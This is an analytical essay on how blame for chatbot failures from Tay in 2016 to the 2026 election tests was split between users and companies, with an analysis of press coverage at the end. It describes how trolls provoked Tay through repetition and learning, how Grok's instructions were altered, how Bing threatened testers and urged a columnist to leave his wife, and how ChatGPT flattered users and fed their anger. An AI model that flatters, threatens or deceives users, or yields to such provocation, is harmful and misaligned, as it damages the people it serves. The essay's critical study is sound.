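# How blame for early chatbot failures was divided between users and designers

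## What happened to Tay, and what it means to blame someone for it

Tay was a chatbot, a program that holds conversations in writing. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down about 16 hours later, after it had praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. The company blamed a group of users who had set out to provoke it. Critics replied that Microsoft had built something easy to provoke and released it on a site with a long record of harassment. Others pointed to the training data, the text from which a chatbot learns its language. Later chatbot scandals have led to similar disputes. To follow them, readers need to know what Tay did, how such a program produces an offensive sentence, and which of several claims people mean when they use the word "blame".

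### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research division and the team behind its search engine, Bing, made the chatbot Tay for Americans aged 18 to 24. It had the persona of a young woman who used slang and emoji. People could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, play games with it, or send it a selfie to comment on. On launch day a spokeswoman told CNNMoney (2016) that Tay was just for entertainment, though Microsoft would use whatever it learned to "inform future products."

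The company published little about how Tay worked. On its website, which Snopes (2016) quoted at length, it named anonymised "public data" as the main source of the replies and mentioned a writing staff that included improvisational comedians. It also promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Anyone who read that would assume Tay learned from its users.

Tay had a predecessor in China called XiaoIce, a chatbot for small talk and companionship that Microsoft released in May 2014, according to *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018). By Tay's launch, XiaoIce had 15 million users according to Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, or 20 million according to Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*. XiaoIce searched a store of recorded online conversations for exchanges that resembled the current one, then ranked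 the possible answers. Tay used the same technology. XiaoIce had run for almost two years without a comparable scandal, which gave Microsoft some reason for confidence. But as Neff and Nagy point out, the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, where harassment and pranks were well established.

Tay's first message, a drawn-out "hello world", went out on the morning of 23 March, and for a few hours the replies were harmless banter. Then, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), somebody on 4chan, a message board known for pranks and offensive humour, shared a link to the account and urged readers to flood it with abuse. Users sent Tay racist and misogynistic remarks, and the account began to post similar ones. It aimed a sexual insult at Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom online mobs had long harassed. Its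 posts were inconsistent. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) cites posts that called feminism a "cancer" and another that declared love for it, all within 15 hours.

Just after midnight the account posted that it needed sleep, and Microsoft took it offline. The Verge counted more than 96,000 posts, and IEEE Spectrum gives more than 95,000. Neff and Nagy report about 93,000, but their figure is the account's total at the end of April, after Microsoft had deleted many of the worst posts, which may explain the gap. By any of these counts, Tay was posting roughly 100 times a minute. In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning researcher Smerity concluded that nobody could have been checking the quality at that rate, so if the program was capable of an insulting reply, users were almost certain to find it.

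A week after the launch, on 30 March, Tay came back. It posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, reported that the messages swamped the feeds of more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft made the account private. This episode matters to the argument about blame because, by Microsoft's own account, the company had switched Tay on by mistake during testing. People tend to leave it out when they argue about Tay, perhaps because it was merely silly. Meyer blamed trolls (users who deliberately provoke a system or feed it bad material) for the offensive posts of the week before, but not for the loop.

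### How a chatbot comes to post something offensive

The simplest way for a chatbot to post a sentence is to repeat what a user types, which it can do without representing what the sentence means. Tay did this when users typed "repeat after me", a function whose origin remains in dispute.

In February 2015, Coca-Cola ran a Twitter bot that repeated other people's words as cheerful pictures made of text characters. The campaign accompanied a Super Bowl advertisement about a kinder internet, and Coca-Cola invited people to trigger the bot by answering unpleasant tweets with the hashtag #MakeItHappy. Max Read, then a writer for the gossip and news site Gawker, recalled years later that a colleague tested the bot with a white nationalist slogan, which it reproduced in the shape of a balloon dog. Gawker then built its own bot to send Coca-Cola the opening of Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, line by line.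 According to The Drum's *Coca-Cola scraps #MakeItHappy Twitter promo following Gawker hijack* (2015), several hours passed before Coca-Cola's staff noticed and shut the campaign down. Coca-Cola blamed Gawker in a statement and called the prank an example of the negativity that the campaign opposed. Read remembers the advertising press and many Twitter users taking the company's side.

Coca-Cola's bot is a simple case because it applied a fixed rule without learning anything, and every offensive word came from the user.

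A chatbot can also change in response to its conversations while the public is using it, which engineers call online learning. Suppose a user sends such a bot a slur in the morning. The software adds the exchange to its store of possible replies, or adjusts its internal settings so that similar wording becomes more likely. In the afternoon a different user asks an innocent question and gets the slur back, though the user who sent it may have left hours ago. According to IEEE Spectrum, Microsoft planned for Tay to learn this way. Vanian also reported a more limited feature, in which Tay would record its conversations with a person to tailor its replies to that person, which need not affect anyone else.

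A chatbot can also pick up abusive language from its source text, before any member of the public types a word. Smerity illustrates this with Mark V. Shaney, a program that posted on the discussion network Usenet in 1984. It picked each word according to how often that word had followed the previous few in its source text, so "once upon a" nearly always led to "time". If the source text often puts an insult after the name of an ethnic group, a program of this sort will do the same, with no troll involved. Later systems use far more elaborate neural networks, but they also depend on the text they start from. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) review evidence that such models reproduce, and can amplify, the derogatory associations in their training data. They also caution against looking for causes in the data alone, because choices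 about the model can make the problem worse and a model with cleaner data can still produce abuse when a user asks for it in the right way.

The clearest example came in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a chatbot on 4chan posts, chosen because they were offensive, and released it there. He also put the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune (2022) reported that people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times before Hugging Face's chief executive restricted access.

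Smerity thought it entirely possible that Tay did no online learning. In that case it was a frozen model, which means that its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output, stayed the same while people used it. A frozen model can still appear to learn during a conversation, because the software feeds the earlier messages back in with each new one. Some products also keep notes about a user and add them to later prompts. Neither practice changes the parameters. A company may save conversations and train its next version on them, but then its staff have a chance to inspect the text first. Most chatbots in wide use today are frozen in this sense.

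Whether a chatbot keeps learning from its conversations determines how far one user's conduct can reach. A user who goads a frozen model into a slur gets a slur in that conversation, though on Twitter the conversation was public, so the harm could still spread. If the bot is still learning, it may also repeat the slur in conversations with strangers.

It can be very hard to tell from the outside which of these things has happened. One user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and it replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." Nobody had told Tay to repeat that. IEEE Spectrum takes it as evidence that Tay had absorbed language from the trolls. But a program that had never learned from users could also have produced it by joining fragments of older text, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* notes that Microsoft identified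 its training material only as "public data". The reply could therefore mean either that trolls corrupted Tay or that Microsoft shipped it that way.

Dinan and colleagues use "Tay effect" for systems that generate harmful content themselves and "Eliza effect" for systems that go along with a hateful user, as Eliza was a 1960s program that turned people's statements back on them. The name "Tay effect" implies, probably by accident, that the fault lay with Tay rather than its users. But The Verge searched through Tay's posts the day after the launch and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. On that evidence, much of Tay's output is an example of the Eliza effect.

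### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

Suppose a café puts a blackboard and a box of chalk on the pavement and invites passers-by to write on it. Overnight somebody writes an insult about the family next door, and the family reads it in the morning.

The writer made a causal contribution to this, meaning that the writer helped to bring it about. So did the café, by providing the board, and the shop that sold the chalk. Causal contributions are common, and most of them are innocent.

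Blame also requires fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose conditions for blame include that the act caused the harm and that the person was at fault because the act made harm inappropriately likely. The writer of the insult meets both conditions. Whether the café owner does depends on what he could have expected. He has a share in the fault if the board collected insults last month and he left it out unwatched again, but probably not if it was the first such board in a quiet street. Lawyers and engineers use the term "foreseeable misuse" for wrong use that a maker could reasonably have expected and so may have to guard against.

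Accountability is the duty to explain what happened, answer for it and put it right. The owner owes the family an explanation and a clean board even if nobody thinks he is at fault, because the board is his. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes an accountable party as one that must justify itself to others who may question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. It notes that this party can be someone who did not directly cause the harm but who holds a senior position or is best able to explain it.

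Liability is a narrower idea, a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. For a rude sentence in chalk, perhaps neither the writer nor the owner is liable. Software makers have often used their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what a product does, while still owning it and profiting from it. Cooper and colleagues call this pattern "ownership without liability".

Much of the quarrel over Tay comes from confusing causal contribution with fault. Trolls clearly helped cause Tay's failure, and those who set out to make it praise Hitler were also at fault, but that does not make Microsoft blameless. One party's fault need not reduce another's, and a careless café owner is still careless even if the person with the chalk was malicious. Training data cannot be at fault, however large its causal contribution, because text makes no choices. Someone who blames the data is either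 identifying only a cause or implicitly blaming the people who selected it and decided how much to filter. The same goes for blaming "the algorithm".

The case against Microsoft therefore depends largely on what it could have expected, which is why the Coca-Cola episode matters. Only 13 months earlier, a prank on the same site had led Coca-Cola's corporate account to post Hitler's words. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, brought it up the day after Tay's launch. The episode was a very direct warning that people would feed Tay vile sentences to repeat, but it gave much less warning about online learning or training data, since Coca-Cola's bot involved neither. A company that had read about the prank might have blocked repetition and still released a bot with offensive source text.

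### Later cases

Several later chatbots revived the question of who was at fault:

- **December 2016:** Microsoft released Zo, Tay's successor, which shut down conversations about politics and religion.
- **January 2021:** the South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman, after it produced slurs against minorities.
- **June 2022:** Kilcher's 4chan-trained bot drew protests from AI researchers.
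- **August 2022:** Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public, and users soon published antisemitic replies from it.
- **February 2023:** Microsoft's Bing chatbot, with the internal code name Sydney, produced threats and declarations of love in long conversations.
- **July 2025:** Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Hitler on X, the former Twitter.

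## How companies explained the failures

A company usually explains an embarrassing chatbot failure publicly within a few days. It knows things that outsiders do not, such as what the logs contain and which filters were running, but it also has to consider its customers, investors and sometimes lawyers. Its statement is therefore weak evidence of what caused the failure, though it is good evidence of the position the company chose to take in public.

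A company can assign blame through grammar alone. "Users abused the bot" and "we released a bot that anyone could abuse" may describe the same event, but they place the blame differently. When reading each statement, it helps to ask who or what does the harm in the sentence, what the company names as the fault, and what it promises to change. The answers to these questions are not always consistent.

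### What Microsoft told reporters about Tay

On Thursday 24 March 2016, the day after Tay's launch, Microsoft gave reporters at least two explanations. One attributed the trouble to learning. The Washington Times (2016) quoted it from the International Business Times: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," and those responses were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it." Ingram quoted a shorter version without the part about people's interactions. This explanation probably came first, because in it Microsoft promised only "some adjustments" and did not mention taking Tay offline.

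In the shorter version of Microsoft's statement, no one is at fault. Tay is learning, and some of its replies are bad, as a small child's might be. In the longer version, Microsoft hinted that other people contributed to those replies but accused no one.

The company's other explanation blamed users. TechRadar printed it in full in *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*. A spokesperson wrote that within 24 hours Microsoft had become aware of "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", and had taken Tay offline as a result. The news agency AFP received the same account for *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). In this account, the users are at fault and Microsoft only noticed the abuse and stepped in. Yet Microsoft again promised "adjustments", which Tay would not have needed if malicious users had been the whole problem.

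Microsoft did not explain what it meant by "commenting skills." The phrase may refer to the "repeat after me" function, in which case Microsoft had let any stranger dictate posts to an account that carried its name, as Coca-Cola had done the year before. Or it may refer to Tay's ability to reply to people at all, in which case the "abuse" consisted of talking to a chatbot about things its maker disliked. The two readings support quite different views of who was at fault.

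In *Microsoft kills 'inappropriate' AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016), the Los Angeles Times summed up Microsoft's position as blaming "some really mean people" for everything. It then quoted the computer scientist Kris Hammond as saying, "I can't believe they didn't see this coming."

### What "full responsibility" covered

The next day Peter Lee, a senior executive in Microsoft's research division, published a fuller account, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Defenders of Microsoft's conduct can cite Lee's apology and his use of the words "full responsibility", while critics can cite his use of the words "coordinated attack".

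Microsoft said that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay." The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and that Tay tweeted reprehensible things as a result. It added, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time."

Lee took full responsibility, but only for failing to foresee one kind of attack.

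Lee still conceded that the attack was foreseeable when he called the failure to anticipate it an "oversight", because an oversight is something a person ought to have noticed. The emailed statement had contained no such admission.

Microsoft had chosen to put Tay on Twitter and to let it post roughly 100 times a minute. It had also chosen the source text and whatever feature the attackers exploited. Lee mentioned only the choice of Twitter, which he presented as obvious, calling the site the "logical place" to reach a massive group of users. He did not discuss whether a slower or smaller release would have been wiser.

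That omission matters because some precautions work even if nobody foresees a particular attack. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert whom Ingram quoted from Business Insider, said Microsoft could have blocked a list of terms, narrowed the range of replies, or had people check Tay's posts for the first few days, even if that slowed it down. A moderator can remove a post praising Hitler without knowing how a user obtained it. If Azhar was right, "not seeing this possibility" was only part of what Microsoft got wrong, and perhaps the more forgivable part.

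Lee wrote that Microsoft had "implemented a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". The last phrase suggests that the testers were mainly finding out whether people enjoyed talking to Tay rather than trying to make it fail. The filtering claim is also hard to reconcile with Ingram's report the day before that Microsoft had apparently not filtered specific terms such as racist labels and common expletives. Both could be true, since a filter can cover sensitive topics and miss crude words, but Lee gave too little detail to tell.

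Lee also wrote that the tweets did not represent "who we are or what we stand for, nor how we designed Tay". Taken literally, the last part contradicts the rest of the post, because a vulnerability in Tay is part of what Microsoft designed. He probably meant only that nobody at Microsoft wanted Tay to say such things. That was surely true, but the critics had accused the company of carelessness, not intent. Scatter Lab made a similar disclaimer in 2021, when its chatbot Luda produced slurs.

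Accountability includes a duty to explain, and the post explained little. The BBC pointed out in *Tay* that Lee did not elaborate on what the vulnerability was. Without that detail, nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether the attackers had done something ingenious or had simply typed "repeat after me", though a company has reasonable grounds for not describing a vulnerability it has yet to fix.

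At the end of the post, Lee partly took back the admission he had made in the middle. He argued that the challenges were as much social as technical, that Microsoft could not predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", and that progress required trying systems out with many people, often in public. If public mistakes are unavoidable, then overlooking one is not much of a fault. This argument is partly fair, since nobody can test for everything, but other people bore the consequences of Microsoft's mistake. Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, wrote on Twitter that designers in 2016 who did not ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed.

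In line with his diagnosis, Lee said Microsoft would fix the specific vulnerability and bring Tay back only when it was confident it could "better anticipate malicious intent". Five days later the company accidentally switched Tay back on and the chatbot got stuck in a loop, which anticipating malice better would not have prevented.

### A promise from the users of BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that could search the internet, on 5 August 2022. Tay was well known in the field by then, and Meta divided responsibility between itself and users before anything had gone wrong. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users of the demo had to be over 18, acknowledge that it was for research and entertainment and might make untrue or offensive statements, and agree "not to intentionally trigger the bot to make offensive statements".

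Meta's pledge made provoking the chatbot a breach of an agreement, which strengthened the case against users who did it. But the pledge did nothing to correct the chatbot's output, and its wording showed that Meta had foreseen the provocation. Companies can later rely on such terms in a dispute, as OpenAI did when it cited a user's breaches of its terms in court.

The demo produced offensive replies within days. Fortune's David Meyer reported in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* (2022) that the bot had repeated antisemitic tropes and denied that Donald Trump lost the 2020 election. It had also claimed to be a Christian and a plumber. Its descriptions of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ranged from "great and a very smart man" to "too creepy and manipulative".

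Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, responded on 8 August in a note that the company added to its launch post. She mentioned the pledge but did not accuse anyone of breaking it. She wrote that offensive replies were "painful to see", but that public demos were important for building robust systems. Meta had already written in the launch post that all conversational AI agents are known to produce unsafe or biased remarks at times. That wording attributed the harm to the general state of chatbot technology rather than to anyone in particular.

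Pineau's defence depends on an argument that the launch post explains more fully. Researchers had mostly studied chatbots in conversation with hired annotators, who do not talk as the public does, so some failures will appear only when the public joins in. A demo collects those failures, and the company trains the next version on them to reduce offensive replies. Publishing the data lets other researchers do the same.

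Lee had made a looser version of this argument six years earlier. Meta's was better because the company had warned people in advance about what the bot might do and had confined the replies to a web page that adults in the United States had to seek out. Tay posted on a public network, where its insults could reach people who had never agreed to take part. David Meyer, who could not use the demo from Germany, thought it "fair enough" to expose a research system to the public in this way. The argument justifies having some public test, but it does not establish that the bot was ready for this one or that Meta had already found the problems it could find in private.

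Pineau also said that the company had collected 70,000 conversations and that a quarter of the participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 of the bot's messages. They had flagged 0.11 percent of its responses as inappropriate, 1.36 percent as nonsensical and 1 percent as off-topic. If the first percentage applies to all 260,000 messages, users flagged just under 300 as inappropriate. But this counts only the responses that people chose to report. Someone who set out to extract an antisemitic remark had little reason to press the thumbs-down button after getting one, and someone who believed the conspiracy theory had no reason to. The true rate could be much higher, but it can't be calculated from Meta's figures.

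Meta AI also said in its launch post that it had developed algorithms to filter out or discount suspicious feedback, including one that looked at a user's whole record across conversations and learned which users to trust. These algorithms responded directly to the fear that trolls would teach a chatbot to be hateful. But Meta described a cycle in which it collected conversations, improved the model and released it again, so the bot may not have been learning from users as they typed. If it was not, trolls could hardly have taught it to deny an election result over its first weekend. The replies would have come from the model as Meta released it, its internet searches and whatever the user had typed in that conversation.

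### Galactica and the charge of misuse

Meta kept the BlenderBot 3 demo running, but three months later it withdrew the demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists that it had put online in mid-November 2022. The company had promised that Galactica could summarise papers, solve equations and "reason about scientific knowledge". Vice reported that academics who tried it got authoritative-sounding articles with no research behind them, and references that credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that in every case he tried, the output was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative".

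The computer scientist Willie Agnew noted that searching Galactica for "racism", "AIDS" and "queer theory" returned nothing. Automated filters were probably the reason. If so, Meta had prepared for offensive output, a failure already familiar from Tay and BlenderBot, but had done less about output that was inoffensive but false.

Meta took the Galactica demo down in the week it launched. In the official explanation, posted on the project's Twitter account, the team said it appreciated the community's feedback and had "paused the demo for now". It added that researchers could still get the models. Meta did not name a fault or say that anyone had done harm, and the pause was the only sign in the statement that something had gone wrong.

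Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, more bluntly blamed the critics for the harm in a post on his own account. He wrote that the demo was offline, so it was no longer possible to have fun by "casually misusing it", and ended with "Happy?"

On a charitable reading, LeCun thought people had judged Galactica by a standard it was never meant to meet. He had compared it to driver assistance in a car, meaning that it helps writers who keep checking its output. On that view, asking for a finished article and then mocking the result is a kind of misuse, and "casually misusing" fairly describes people who asked for absurd articles as a joke.

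"Misuse" is a poor description of what Black did, because he asked a scientific tool for scientific text, which was the purpose Meta had advertised. When a product invents a source while someone is using it as its maker recommends, that is an accident in ordinary use, and calling it misuse shifts the blame to the person who discovered it. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) attributes the gap between Meta's promises and the model's "abysmal outputs" to the technology. It argues that a language model of this kind cannot do some of the scientific reasoning that its promoters claimed for it. If this is right, more careful use would not have prevented the failures.

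### Bing Chat and the long conversation

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot inside its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. Within days, testers were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. In the best-known conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had talked to it for about two hours, and Microsoft treated the episode as a problem with the length of conversations.

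Microsoft gave its first account on 15 February, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. Most of the post is upbeat. Testers in more than 169 countries had tried the product, and 71 percent of the ratings on its answers were positive. Further down, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive "or be prompted/provoked" to give replies that were unhelpful or out of line with "our designed tone".

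Microsoft's phrase "prompted/provoked" blurs an important difference. Every user prompts a chatbot, because typing something is the only way to use it, while provoking one is what trolls do. Because Microsoft did not choose between the two words, the reader cannot tell whether the people who received threats had done anything unusual.

Microsoft then gave two causes, both concerning the model. Very long sessions could confuse it about which question it was answering. It also tended to reflect the user's tone, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". The second cause makes the user partly responsible, since a hostile person would get their own hostility back. It may explain some of the quarrels, but it does not explain the conversation with Roose very well, because he had not declared love to Bing and tried to change the subject when Bing declared love to him. Confusion after two hours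 of talk is more plausible there, although "confusion" is a loose word for whatever produced such a persistent declaration.

Other complaints were about errors that a tester could run into with a single question, regardless of the length of the conversation. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing had failed basic questions about the current year, made mistakes in financial calculations and described future events in the past tense.

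On 17 February Microsoft acted on its diagnosis by limiting chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, each turn being a question and a reply. It announced the limits in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. After five turns the user had to start a new conversation, and the software cleared the old one so that it would not confuse the model. Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

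The 1 percent figure understates how many conversations were at risk. Microsoft had said the trouble started at 15 questions, or 30 messages if replies are counted, and the figure leaves out conversations that passed that point but stopped short of 50 messages.

Four days later, Microsoft sounded more relaxed in a third post, which an online forum reproduced as *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*. It said long sessions had confused the model in "a handful of cases". It called these "atypical use cases" that it would not typically find in internal testing, and said finding them was the reason for a public preview. Because testers had asked for longer chats, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, and planned to reach 100 per day. It also announced a test of a setting that would let people choose a more precise or more creative tone.

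None of the three posts blames trolls. Microsoft thanked the testers who held long conversations, and mentioned the two-hour sessions with some pride. But the excuse that the use was atypical deserves some suspicion, because a company can easily have an employee talk to a chatbot for two hours before the public does. Microsoft also wrote that it had not "fully envision[ed]" people using the chat for social entertainment, though its own XiaoIce had been providing small talk and companionship since 2014, to 40 million people by Lee's count.

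The turn limit was a simple rule that Microsoft could impose at once. If conversation length really was the cause, the company could have imposed the same limit on the first day and relaxed it as the evidence came in. Microsoft did not discuss how this affected its share of the blame.

### Statements that blamed the design

Some companies have openly blamed their own work. OpenAI did so in the spring of 2025, after an update made ChatGPT so flattering that it praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. The company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly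 off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements looked good, and later called this a mistake. It promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block future launches.

Users helped cause the problem, since people tend to reward flattery, but OpenAI blamed its own decision about how much weight to give their clicks, not the clicks themselves. Microsoft could have explained Tay in the same way, by saying that people fed it bad material and that the company decided what Tay would do with it. OpenAI may have found it easier to be frank because the users who clicked a thumb button had meant no harm, so there was no one else who was obviously to blame.

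xAI did have villains available in 2025, and its explanations still concentrated on its own software. In May its chatbot Grok, which answers people on X when they tag it, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. On 15 May xAI wrote on X that there had been an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's standing instructions, which are the text that a company feeds to a model ahead of anything the user types. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. xAI promised to publish the instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

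xAI's explanation clears users of all blame. It also does not name the person who changed the instructions. By calling the change unauthorised, xAI separated that person from the company, but it was responsible for who could edit the instructions. By promising a review process, xAI also came close to admitting that the existing one had failed.

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company's explanation changed over the following days, as Microsoft's had after Tay's failure in 2016. On 8 July xAI wrote that it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. The next day Elon Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated, which divided the blame between the system's weakness and the users who exploited it. On 12 July xAI apologised for "horrific behavior". It said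 that an update to code outside the language model had, for 16 hours, exposed Grok to the influence of users' posts, including extremist ones.

xAI went on to quote the instructions that it held responsible. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and that it should match the tone of the post it was answering and keep its reply engaging. With those instructions in place, xAI explained, Grok went along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused. The company deleted the old code and promised to publish the new instructions.

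xAI's explanation is much better than Lee's unnamed vulnerability, because readers can look at the instructions and judge whether they would have the effect xAI described. But xAI blamed "an update" without saying who wrote it. It also insisted that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, which outsiders could not check. Instructions to be blunt and to match a stranger's tone contain no praise of Hitler, so that had to come from the users' posts, the training data or both.

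xAI had begun to publish Grok's instructions as a remedy in May, so in July outsiders could see that it had recently added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. They could also see that it removed the line as the scandal broke. xAI's explanation of 12 July focused on other lines. Perhaps those were the ones that mattered, but without the published instructions nobody outside the company would have known to ask about the line it had removed. xAI had been willing to blame its own code, but this did not become a habit in Musk's companies. During the scandal over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, X publicly warned the users.

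### The election test of 2026

The most recent dispute concerns wrong answers to ordinary questions. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The test covered 151,872 answers to common voter questions across 63 closely fought races. Accuracy varied substantially between services, and the answers to English and Spanish questions differed significantly.

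NPR covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). In October, 14 percent of the answers to practical questions about voting were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test went through its developer interface, which programmers use to send prompts directly to a model without the consumer app. Anthropic was therefore blaming the test method. The objection is reasonable in principle, since a voter who uses the app may get protections that a programmer does not. But the nonprofit answered that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface. If that is correct, the choice of interface explains little of the one-in-three rate. Microsoft said that it had improved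 Copilot's election answers, but did not address who or what was at fault.

Anthropic's own publications about the election discuss misuse at some length. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on 14 October, described safeguards that direct people to accurate voting information. The company also analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent of American conversations in its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent contained requests that broke its election rules. After the vote, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the share of conversations about elections or voting had risen to more than 5 percent on Election Day, and that misuse had remained rare.

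Rare misuse is good news, but it doesn't address the test results. Someone who asks how to register and gets an outdated answer hasn't misused the chatbot. When election questions rise tenfold, the same error rate affects about ten times as large a share of conversations, and this happens on the day when a wrong answer is hardest to correct.

### The statements compared

In nearly all of these cases the company changed its system or withdrew it, even where it had blamed malicious users. Doing so was not an admission of fault, since a company can change its software far more easily than it can change the public. But it does mean that the company had some control over the outcome, so it is hard to argue that the users were the whole explanation.

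| Statement | Who or what does the harm | What the company names as the fault | What it promises or does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, early comment, March 2016 | Tay, "as it learns" | Nothing directly; a hint about some people's interactions | "Some adjustments" |
| Tay, emailed statement, March 2016 | "Some users" | Coordinated abuse of Tay's "commenting skills" | Tay offline; adjustments |
| Tay, Lee's post, March 2016 | Attackers who exploit a vulnerability; Tay, which tweets | The attack, and Microsoft's failure to foresee it | A fix for the vulnerability; no return until Microsoft can better anticipate malice |
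| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Conversational AI in general | The state of the art; the pledge also rules out deliberate provocation | More public conversations, feedback and retraining |
| Galactica, official statement, November 2022 | Nobody | Nothing | Demo paused; models still open to researchers |
| Galactica, LeCun's remark, November 2022 | The people who tried it | "Casually misusing it" | Nothing |
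| Bing Chat, February 2023 | A confused model that users have "prompted/provoked" | Very long sessions and the model's habit of reflecting tone | Five turns per session, soon six; a choice of tone |
| ChatGPT's flattery, spring 2025 | OpenAI's update | OpenAI's training choices and its decision to launch | Update withdrawn; bad behaviour can block a launch |
| Grok, May 2025 | An unnamed person who changed the instructions | A breach of company policy | Published instructions, review of changes, constant monitoring |
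| Grok, xAI's explanation of 12 July 2025 | An update to the code | Old instructions that made Grok follow users' posts | Code deleted; new instructions published |
| Election test, Anthropic's reply, 2026 | The method of the test | Use of the developer interface, where safeguards may have been inactive | Election safeguards that it had already announced |
| Election test, Microsoft's reply, 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | Improved election answers in Copilot |

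## What studies of press coverage and public reaction found

Most people probably learned about Tay from the news, not from Peter Lee's blog post. In *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) tried to measure how the press treated Microsoft's account of a coordinated attack. They concluded that journalists had largely adopted this account and blamed the users. Their figures support that conclusion, but less strongly than the paper suggests.

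### Fifty-six stories

Researchers from Pompeu Fabra University in Spain collected 56 stories about Tay from 13 news websites. Three coders then applied content analysis, which means sorting texts into categories by fixed rules and counting them. The categories were five frames, or angles that make some causes and actors in a news story prominent and leave others out. Semetko and Valkenburg had systematised these frames in 2000 for a study of news about European politics: conflict, the human or emotional side, economic consequences, morality, and responsibility for causing or solving the problem.

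The coders agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Responsibility was the main frame in half of the stories, or about 28, and eight of those also used the conflict frame. Human interest came third. No story used the economic or the moral frame. A story about a chatbot that praised Hitler counts as using the moral frame only if it appeals to religious tenets or moral prescriptions.

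A story counts towards the responsibility frame whether it blames trolls or Microsoft, so the coders also recorded whom each story held responsible, what it gave as the cause and whom it treated as harmed. The table converts the researchers' published percentages into approximate numbers of stories.

| What the coders recorded | Share of stories | Approximate number out of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible: Twitter users | 40% | 22 |
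| Responsible: Microsoft | 17% | 9 or 10 |
| Cause: an orchestrated attack by users | a third | 19 |
| Cause: the interaction between people and Tay's software | 18% | 10 |
| Cause: a failure of the machine-learning code | 14% | 8 |
| Harmed: Tay, as a human being or "baby robot" | 33% | 18 or 19 |
| Harmed: women and the ethnic and religious groups that Tay insulted | 12% | 7 |
| Harmed: Twitter users or people in general | 9% | 5 |
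| Harmed: artificial intelligence as a technology | 9% | 5 |
| Harmed: Microsoft | 5% | 3 |

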